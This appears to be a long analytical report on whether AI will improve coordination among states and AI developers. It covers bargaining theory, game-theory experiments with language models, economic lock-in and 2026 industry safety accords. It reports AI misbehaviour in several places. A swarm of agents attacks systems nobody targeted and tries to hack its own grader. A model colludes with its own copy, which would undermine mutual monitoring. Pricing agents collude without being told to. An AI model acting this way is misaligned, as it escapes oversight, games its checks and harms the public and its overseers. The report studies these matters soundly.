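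A slower shift is much less dangerous. If B's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, waiting could be worth up to 10 + (0.45 × 90 − 10) = 40.5 to B, so A could give B enough to prevent a war. In this example, A can do so only if B's chance falls by less than about 5.6 percentage points in the first year.

Fearon points out that a declining state like B is motivated by fear of the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not by fear of a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have held it to that promise a few years later. Fearon doubts that this caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk war.

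The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to the period before one state develops superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war. The rising state could reduce this risk by giving away part of what makes it stronger. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals gain some too, to reduce the risk of war. An AI leader could similarly share its models or chips, but it would give up some of the lead it had worked for.

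A large advantage to striking first creates a similar problem. Suppose the side that attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, the prize is worth 100 and each side loses 10 by fighting. Each side then expects 60 from attacking first and needs at least that much to stay peaceful, but there is only 100 to divide. AI-run cyberattacks might create such an advantage if they could disable the other side's weapons before it responded. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause wars on their own, since the powers that fought in 1914 had been at peace with the same weapons. But these advantages narrow the range of workable deals, which makes every other obstacle to a deal more dangerous.

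### When several deals are fair

Rivals with full information and reliable promises still have to agree on one of many possible deals. The economist Thomas Schelling described a buyer whose board has authorized at most $16,000 for a house. If the buyer can prove this, the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has also made a binding commitment to take no less than $19,000, there is no sale, even if both would otherwise have accepted $17,500.

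AI systems could fail in the same way if their developers build different ideas of fairness into them. In *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, a Center on Long-Term Risk paper, Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues trained agents on a repeated game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything.

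Some agents aimed for the largest total, which favors B, and others aimed for equality, which favors S. Every agent punished partners that departed from its rule. When both agents aimed for the largest total, one averaged 3.97 and the other 1.01. When both aimed for equality, they got 2 each. When their aims differed, both got 0.

Agents trained by a different method, with no built-in rule of fairness, also did worse with unfamiliar partners, earning only about half as much with a partner from another training run as with the one they had trained alongside. Tests that pair an AI system with its own training partner can therefore make it look far more cooperative than it would be with a rival's system.

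Developers could avoid this kind of miscoordination by agreeing on a rule beforehand. Or each agent could list the rules it would accept, and the two could choose one that appears on both lists. But if one agent lists both rules and the other lists only its favorite, the first does worse. Each agent therefore has a reason to list only its favorite, and if both do, they may get nothing.

A slowdown in AI development could easily run into this problem. Suppose two developers want to slow down. The leader proposes that each cut its computing power by 30 percent, and the follower proposes that both cap it at the same level. Each proposal is a reasonable way to treat them equally, but each favors the developer that made it.

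### Tools for honesty and commitment

Assadi suggests several ways technology could remove these obstacles. AI assistants might help leaders foresee the results of their choices and negotiate deals too complicated for people to work out. The First World War might not have happened if German, Russian and Austrian leaders had understood that they were starting a total war. An assistant would also be less likely than an angry minister to walk out of negotiations.

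Zero-knowledge proofs could help with private information by letting someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, suppose you want to convince a color-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, have different colors. Your friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. If you correctly say 20 times in a row whether they were swapped, the chance of doing so by guessing is less than one in a million. Your friend now knows that the balls have different colors, but not which one is red.

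Assadi thinks a method like this might let the United States prove that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, without making its weapons easier to find. In the earlier example, if B could prove that its cost of fighting was low, A would demand only 55. If B offered no proof, A could conclude that B's cost was high and demand 75. B would accept either demand, so there would be no war.

A leader's resolve is harder to prove than a fact stored in a computer. Reliable lie detectors would help, but current ones don't work well. AI systems that make decisions themselves might be able to show one another more of what they intend.

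Escrow could make promises more believable. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues have proposed that countries deposit large sums when they join an environmental treaty and lose the money if they break the treaty. In the ten-year example, A could gain 37 by breaking the even split after one year, since B would still be owed 45 and would settle for 8. A deposit of more than 37 would remove the temptation, as long as A couldn't seize the deposit back after becoming stronger. Cryptographic escrow services don't need a bank or government to hold the money, though so far their users are mostly criminals, such as ransomware gangs.

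Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have suggested that rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement by themselves. A state that had helped build one could no longer quietly back out of the agreement.

Any of these tools could fail if technology helps deception more than detection, or if rivals can't trust the code they share. Assadi expects future actors to devote substantial resources to becoming easier to trust, as people already do to protect their reputations, but thinks it is far too early to be confident whether openness or deception will prevail.

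### Will advanced AIs coordinate almost perfectly?

Some researchers expect advanced AI systems to have hardly any trouble cooperating with one another. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Assadi, wrote in 2022 that "any system of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent." On this view, AI systems could show one another their code and rewrite it to guarantee that they would keep a promise or carry out a threat.

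Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, has proposed that AI systems could go further and merge. Suppose two systems with different goals each control 50 units of resources, and a war between them would destroy 20. Instead of fighting, they could build a new system that gives both goals equal weight, transfer all their resources to it and shut down. Neither could break the deal afterward, because neither would exist. But each would first have to make sure the new system had the agreed goals.

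Dai also points out that developers can explore a much wider range of minds than evolution did. Since coordinating well is a large competitive advantage, he expects some of the minds that win out to be much better at it than humans.

Robin Hanson finds it implausible that AI will be vastly better at coordination, and would need much stronger arguments to believe it. He and Dai disagree partly about why coordination fails today. Dai thinks it fails mostly because people have different values, a problem that merging would fix. Hanson replies that even actors with perfectly matched values can coordinate badly. If he is right, a merged system could still have trouble managing its many parts, as large companies do.

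Assadi doubts that AI systems will be able to read one another's code. If they are much larger versions of today's neural networks, they may not understand their own workings much better than we understand our brains. They might redesign themselves to be more readable to help them cooperate, but nobody knows how much capability they would have to give up.

The researcher Matthew Barnett expects AI systems to get better at coordinating gradually, with some better at it than others. He thinks their ability will be only modestly above the human level when people hand over control of the world to AI. Until then, he expects AI systems with different goals to mostly trade and obey laws, because they would usually lose more by fighting. He also expects people to see power becoming more concentrated, so they could react before it went too far. Reacting in time would require people to coordinate,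 which is hardest when the AI systems are also making them rich.

### Reading a rival's strategy

Experiments on simple programs offer some support for both sides. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read one another's source code before playing. Analyzing an opponent's code was so hard that the top three programs ignored it and played randomly.

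Language models have made it much easier to predict what a program will do from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Programs that acted partly at random were harder to predict.

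Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had models write programs to play against each other, and revise them after reading the opponent's previous version. Models instructed to deceive where it helped wrote programs that used feints and tried to exploit opponents, but these programs didn't score much better than their opponents. However, a short program is far easier to inspect than a neural network, and an error rate of 12 percent would be alarming in an arms treaty.

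Glass ran a tournament in which strategies were short texts instead of code. Each text set out when to share 60 units equally and when to keep them all, and a language model read both players' texts and applied the rules. A player's utility was logarithmic in the units they received, so sharing lowered it by 0.68 and receiving a share raised it by 3.43. A player therefore gained by sharing with up to five others if that persuaded one more player to share.

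In a tournament of nine strategies, the winner shared with anyone who would share with it. The strategy that always kept everything came last, because only the one that always shared gave it anything. This suggests that openness could make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish actors. But every player was certain to follow its text, which is hard for rivals to prove.

### How language models behave

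More reasoning can make a model less generous. In a Carnegie Mellon University study, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player either kept its points or gave them to a common pool, which the researchers doubled and divided equally. A player who contributed 100 points got back only 50 from that contribution, but if all four contributed 100, each ended with 200.

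The study compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model contributed.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking) | 99 | 93 |

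Differences in training could explain part of these gaps, but GPT-4o's contribution rate also fell from 96 to 33 percent when Li and Shirado made it reason in 15 steps.

In a single game, keeping the points is the best choice for a selfish player, so the reasoning models may just have been better at analyzing the game. But over ten rounds, keeping the points greatly reduced their earnings. Groups of four GPT-4o models earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but the more o1 models a group contained, the less the group earned in total. The models weren't told how many rounds there would be, or even that the game would repeat.

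Newer models can behave selfishly without reasoning at length. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 50,000 decisions from six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model was told to maximize its own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The newer models nearly always chose the selfish option, with or without step-by-step reasoning.

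The researchers then added arrangements that should, in theory, let selfish players cooperate. The table shows the average share of the possible gain from cooperation that the models achieved. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Share of possible gain | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners each round, with their past behavior visible | 23–32% | Not tested |
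| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| A mediator that players can let choose for them | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts with payments between players | 80% | 100% |

One of the games shows how a contract can work. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract that makes any defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then yields 3 − 2 = 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector yields 2 instead of 0. Cooperation is now the better choice whatever the other player does.

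The models had to write the contracts and vote on them, and one good proposal was often enough to get everyone to cooperate. This suggests that AI negotiators could be useful even if they are selfish. But the game enforced every contract automatically, and the mediator always did what it had announced. Rival states have no enforcer, so their situation is closer to repeated play, which worked less well at first, or to a reputation system, which worked worst.

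How much a model cooperates depends heavily on the setup. GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time in Li and Shirado's game but only about 20 percent of the time in a similar game run by Tewolde and colleagues, even though contributors got back half of what they contributed in both games. The instruction to maximize points and the use of step-by-step reasoning may explain much of the difference.

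Models also differ widely. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of identical models decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute, with no manager and no communication. Claude cooperated 100 percent of the time, Gemini 96 percent, DeepSeek 64 percent, Grok 16 percent and Qwen never. Even Claude contributed only half its tokens on average. Qwen also broke the largest share of its explicit promises, 13 percent of 143.

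Groups that mix models from different developers can get very different results. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested whether mixed groups could avoid a shared risk. Every combination of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.20 scored 100 percent, while combinations of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B averaged 9 percent.

Some recent models distinguish between good and bad partners. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 cooperated between 52 and 57 percent of the time overall, but 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with extortionate ones. Reputation mattered less. The models cooperated 62 percent of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42 percent with those who had a bad one.

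All these games are short and have small, artificial stakes, so they are better evidence of how models respond to incentives than of what an AI system would do while negotiating for a government. The results suggest that models can make good use of rules that reward cooperation, but they don't support the idea that smarter models will cooperate on their own.

### A superintelligence that trains alone

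*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) argues that greater capability won't produce cooperation if developers keep training AI as they do now. The paper calls the current approach solipsistic because developers treat the model as the only real actor, training and testing it against things that don't react to it, such as a fixed body of text or a benchmark. After release, people, institutions and other AI systems change their behavior in response to the model, so the world no longer matches the one it was trained on.

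Their opening example is set on a Friday evening in San Francisco. Three competing AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing algorithms treat the false demand as real. Fully booked restaurants have empty tables, and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although each system is doing what its developers trained it to do.

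Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a superintelligence could predict these reactions. No past data covers a world that contains the new system, people change their behavior when they know someone is predicting it, and reactions can combine in an enormous number of ways. Even perfect prediction wouldn't be enough, because people who had no say in a decision may refuse to go along with it.

They also reject the hope that competition will eliminate uncooperative systems, because AI systems often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and their owners can retrain them or hide behind a shell company.

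The argument is a good reason not to treat high benchmark scores as evidence that a system will cooperate. It is weaker as a forecast about superintelligence, because people cooperate well without perfectly predicting everyone's reactions, and an AI system could too. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested could already write contracts that made cooperation worthwhile. Trivedi and colleagues would probably reply that the contracts worked because someone had built the institution around them. They want AI researchers to design such institutions along with the models.

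### Cooperation against everyone else

Trivedi and colleagues cite experiments in which pricing agents based on language models kept prices high without being told to collude, and others in which the agents divided markets between them. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the arrangements they tested could also support collusion.

Better tools for proving honesty would help cartels too. Cartels often break down because members secretly cut prices to win customers. If each firm could prove that it had kept to the agreed price without revealing anything else about its business, the others would have less reason to cheat first.

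AI systems might also collude against the people they work for. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) found that when GPT-5.6 Sol dealt with an agent described as its own continuation, it acted almost as if its goal were to maximize their combined credits. The model also gave its partner's credits more weight when its actions were public. A developer that uses one copy of a model to check another copy's work would not want the copies to cooperate in this way.

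Conditional cooperators may still exploit generous players. The runner-up in Glass's tournament shared only with strategies that were cooperative but not "overly generous", on the grounds that generous players support cheats, so it took everything from the strategy that always shared.

An actor that can bind itself to a promise can also bind itself to a threat. A state could build a machine that was certain to launch a ruinous cyberattack unless a weaker neighbor gave up its chip factories, and then truthfully say it could no longer call the attack off. Two great powers could use a treaty bot to enforce limits on their own weapons, but they could also use one to enforce a plan for dividing a third country between them.

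## Could one actor pull ahead before preferences change?

Growing wealth and moral reflection can improve coordination only among actors who still have some power. If one country or company becomes strong enough to ignore everyone else during the AI transition, the future will depend mostly on what its leaders want at that moment.

Fast change would also affect the two arguments for optimism differently. A boom that multiplied incomes within a decade could satisfy many selfish wants, but it would leave little time for people's moral views to converge.

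### From 15 percent of the world to most of it

According to figures in Assadi, industrialization raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent. China and the United States each have roughly 15 percent today, and a similar acceleration might take one of them to, say, 95 percent.

The British precedent supports a somewhat smaller jump. To go from 1 percent to 15, Britain's output had to grow by a factor about 17.5 times everyone else's. A country that started at 15 percent and outgrew the rest by the same factor would reach about 76 percent. To reach 95 percent, it would have to outgrow them by a factor of 108.

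A country could also pull ahead without its own growth speeding up, if its rivals stagnated. At 3 percent a year, its economy would grow 19-fold in a century while the rest of the world's stayed the same size. But Assadi notes that growth might speed up in many countries at almost the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was.

### How a lead could grow by itself

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson describes how an economic lead might keep widening without conquest. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. Once AI and robots can do nearly all human work, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce still more output. Growth would get faster as the economy got larger.

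In the simplest version, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output, so output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how much size speeds up growth. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and k is 0.001, so they first grow at 6 and 4 percent a year.

| Years | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
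|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Soon afterward the formula gives an infinite output, so real economies would have to stop following it before then. But the smaller country's output has nearly tripled while its share has fallen from 40 percent to 2 percent. Its people could have all the consumer goods they want and still have almost no influence over what happens to the world.

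The example leaves out trade. If countries trade freely, the relevant unit is the trading bloc, so a country with a quarter of world output couldn't outgrow the other three quarters. The leader needs more than half of world output. Forethought puts the United States at about 25 percent and calculates that a rise like Britain's, which it treats as eightfold, would bring the US share to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

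No country can make everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many countries. A leader could still pull ahead after a sudden break in trade. If the break cut every country's output by two-thirds, the leader would keep the same share of the total, and it would soon make up the loss if its economy later doubled every few weeks. The leader might not have to cut off trade, because a credible threat to do so could get it better terms.

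Forethought is more convinced by a different objection, that followers can copy the leader. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. American companies would also want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. A German company might use that AI to learn how to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies.

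So outgrowing the world would take a great deal of coordination. Davidson thinks the leading AI country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to block copying. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or a US-led bloc might extend its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian states.

Members of such a bloc would have reason to fear being left behind in turn. If 51 of 100 equal parties outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Parties that foresee this may prefer that no bloc try to outgrow the rest. Forethought doubts that this fear would prevent an attempt, since a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a national government could stop half its own economy from breaking away.

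A single company is less likely to outgrow the world, though Davidson finds it "strikingly plausible." Suppose a company had $1 trillion of factories and robots and a monopoly on the best AI. If the factories and robots doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital in the rest of the world. If they doubled once a year, the same growth would take nine years, giving rivals and governments plenty of time to respond.

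All of this depends on AI greatly accelerating growth, which most economists don't expect. Davidson calls his own conclusions "lightly held."

### How close is the race?

The leading models are currently close in capability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that a publicly available closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. In May, the research organization Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months in 2026.

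Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The top American developers are closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's capability index, and that Google was closer to the top than it had been since February.

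These gaps suggest that followers have been able to copy quickly, which is evidence against the idea that one developer will easily leave the rest behind. But their size depends on the test:

- *China narrowing AI gap with US*, an October article in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the difference in performance at around 3 percent.
- *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.
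- On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind.
- In a British and American government test of hacking ability, Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top US models averaged 76.2 percent, as Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported.

The public gap may also be smaller than the real one because, as Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Copying may get harder too. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a rival's outputs.

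The advantage from a lead of a few months depends on how fast AI capabilities are growing. If the value of what an actor can do with AI doubles every year, a three-month lead puts the leader 19 percent ahead of a follower, but if it doubles every month, the same lead puts the leader ahead by a factor of eight. So if growth speeds up, the leader's advantage could become much larger even while the follower stays exactly three months behind.

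Power also depends on how many copies of a model an actor can run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. If both countries had equally good models and software efficiency, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China.

But a model that is months behind can still do serious damage. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes that users had not yet received and built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. So a leader that is far ahead in economic output may still have good reason to bargain with whoever controls such a model.

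### Freezing the leader's values

Past rulers could not control the future for long because they died, their successors wanted different things, and new technologies helped their rivals. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill argues that advanced AI could weaken all these sources of change and allow lock-in, where an early decision or distribution of power settles what happens much later.

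MacAskill borrows a definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at some point if its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes are likely afterward. Society can still change after that. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its laws might keep changing for centuries but stay within a narrower range than people would have predicted beforehand.

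A dominant government that wanted to preserve a constitution forever might proceed like this:

1. Train an AI system to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. Make all military and police robots obey that system, and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the system in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check whether later versions still have the same goal.

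MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. Assadi adds that AI systems could preserve complex values much more precisely than books can.

A government could use the same steps to protect open debate or to preserve its leader's prejudices before anyone had examined them. A dictator might still choose to reflect, but would never have to listen to an opponent. Forethought also warns that people who seize this much power are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. If they could design the next generation's preferences, they might not need secret police, because everyone would approve of their rule.

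Lock-in could begin before anyone has the technology to make it permanent. A government that was secure for 10 years might use them to secure the next 20, then the next 40, and so on. Seven such periods would total 1,270 years. If the government had a 90 percent chance of surviving each period, it would have a 48 percent chance of surviving all seven. At a constant 90 percent it would still fall eventually, so permanent control requires its chance of survival to rise with each period.

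Locking in values also requires people to give AI systems exact goals and check that the systems have them, which developers can't yet do reliably. In the experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, a model's ranking of outcomes changed with the kind of text it was writing. A government that tried to lock in its values too early might lock in something it didn't intend.

Lock-in can also happen without a single ruler. If two countries let treaty bots enforce an agreement indefinitely, they might be unable to change it even after discovering it was a mistake.

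### One government for the world

A world government could end many races by ordering everyone to stop. A developer that refused to slow down would have no rival country to move to, and no state would have to worry that another was secretly breaking the rules.

Assadi considers several ways such a government might arise. States could gradually hand over power to international bodies. Today these bodies have little ability to compel anyone. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for instance, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from countries it thinks are building weapons. One country could also conquer the rest, or a new ideology could unite them. Someone trying to predict in the year 600 who would rule the Middle East and North Africa would probably have compared the Persian and Byzantine empires and missed the rise of Islam.

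The main objection is that a bad world government might never end. The economist Bryan Caplan made this case in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), which Assadi quotes. Under a global totalitarian state, elites could not look abroad and see a better way of life. The state could also let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone. Stagnation might even make the state more secure, because following the rule "Avoid all change" is easier than working out which changes are threats. Even a well-meaning world government might decay without competitors, a problem Robin Hanson calls "rot."

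Caplan was describing the worst case, and a world government could be democratic or have very limited powers. The line between a government and a strong alliance isn't always clear. Assadi finds it hard to say whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. A global body that could only inspect data centers and shut down banned AI projects would pose much less danger than one that controlled schools and courts. But to be effective, it would need the power to overrule the strongest states, and anyone who took it over would gain that power too. Assadi suggests that promoting cooperation between separate powers may be more promising.

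### If nobody can be conquered

Assadi's example of a strong defensive advantage is the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, who could keep hunting and gathering because farming societies had no ships that could reach them.

Nuclear weapons give some states a similar kind of safety. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery it could fire at Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence. Assadi suggests that a nuclear-armed coalition with 5 percent of world output might have real leverage over a coalition with the other 95 percent.

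This safety comes from the threat of retaliation, so a good enough missile shield could remove it. Suppose a state can fire 300 warheads in response to an attack. If the attacker's shield stops 99 percent of them, about three get through on average, and the chance that none does is 5 percent. If it stops 99.9 percent, the chance that none gets through is 74 percent. The remaining risk might still deter the attacker, but the weaker state could no longer count on that.

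A Forethought interview discusses whether the United States could get such an advantage from space. Once SpaceX's Starship rocket is flying, the country might have around 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, which it could use to put interceptors in orbit. Rivals could jam or hack the interceptors, aim lasers at them from the ground, or attack launch sites. They would also have a reason to act before all the interceptors were in place.

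Deterrence doesn't stop one country from outgrowing another. A nuclear state could keep all its territory while its share of world output fell to 2 percent, as in the earlier example, without anyone attacking it. Deterrence might also fail to stop a country with a temporary lead from claiming most of the solar system. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so that claim could make the lead permanent.

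Some writers expect distance to protect whoever settles other stars and galaxies. Forethought thinks star systems may be easy to defend long before the expansion of the universe cuts distant galaxies off from one another. On Earth, though, new weapons eventually overcame defensive advantages such as castles and trenches.

If defense did have the advantage in space, the owners of different star systems would have little need to coordinate afterward. But they couldn't stop one another from mistreating the people or digital minds inside their own territory, and whoever got the most at the start could keep it forever. First come, first served would favor the country with the best rockets at the time, and an auction would favor the richest buyers. Star systems could be divided up early, because launching small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and every reachable galaxy might take only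 minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output.

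## Are AI developers and states coordinating more than they did?

AI developers and governments are coordinating more than they did in 2024, but mostly in ways that require them to give up little. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of rival companies called for slower progress, six companies signed a safety accord at the White House, and the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. None of these steps limits how fast anyone may build more capable systems.

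### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each company would define the level at which it considered risks intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

Most leading developers published a framework, though xAI had only a draft by the deadline. But each company chose its own limits and could change them. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The obstacle to coordination was self-interest combined with a commitment problem, since no company could count on its rivals to stay careful.

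### A call to slow down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement calling on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

Soon afterward, the companies had a shared scare. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He was also concerned that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He proposed three steps:

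1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside experts the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

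Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot about safety by studying current models. He says a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all said they agreed with the essay the day it appeared. President Trump was less sympathetic and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

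The executives' statements are weak evidence that they would slow down, because a developer that planned to race would have reason to say the same thing. Anthropic's decision to admit evaluators is better evidence, since the evaluators might find something embarrassing, and it directly addresses the information problem. But Anthropic committed only to the first step, which doesn't require it to slow down. The other two steps depend on what rivals and governments do.

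### When an agreement may be illegal

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

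Their position is awkward for anyone who thinks AI development is a collective action problem. If each developer would wait only if the others did, developers told to decide separately will race. But the plaintiffs' concern is also reasonable. An agreement to delay better products can protect the public, but it can also protect the companies from competition, and customers can't easily tell which it is doing.

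Antitrust law may limit coordination among AI developers. In June, Anthropic raised the possibility of a verified pause and said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did too. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent such a deal. In September, Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let developers discuss safety, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce publication, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question about a formal exemption opposed it but welcomed guidance from regulators.

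The developers face an unusual commitment problem because their government could enforce an agreement among them, but its laws may forbid them from making one.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). The accord covers technical safety controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight.

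It originally had no deadlines, but in December the companies agreed to a timetable, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
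| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The accord goes further than the Seoul promises in that outsiders will examine what the companies do. But it remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. If the companies choose and pay their auditors, the auditors also have a reason to keep them happy. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei offers as a precedent for embedded evaluators, work for the government rather than the banks.

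None of the commitments requires a company to hold back a model that its rivals would release. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The six companies could therefore agree without solving the hardest part of the problem, each company's interest in being first. The White House may yet give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would help hold the companies to their commitments, but a legally required audit still wouldn't slow anyone down unless a bad result had consequences.

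### What should an agreement measure?

Developers who want to limit the speed of progress need some way to measure it. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, suggests that counting the calculations used to train a model would work badly, though it would be the simplest method because large data centers are hard to hide. In recent years, better algorithms have contributed more to the growth in capabilities than extra computing power. Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

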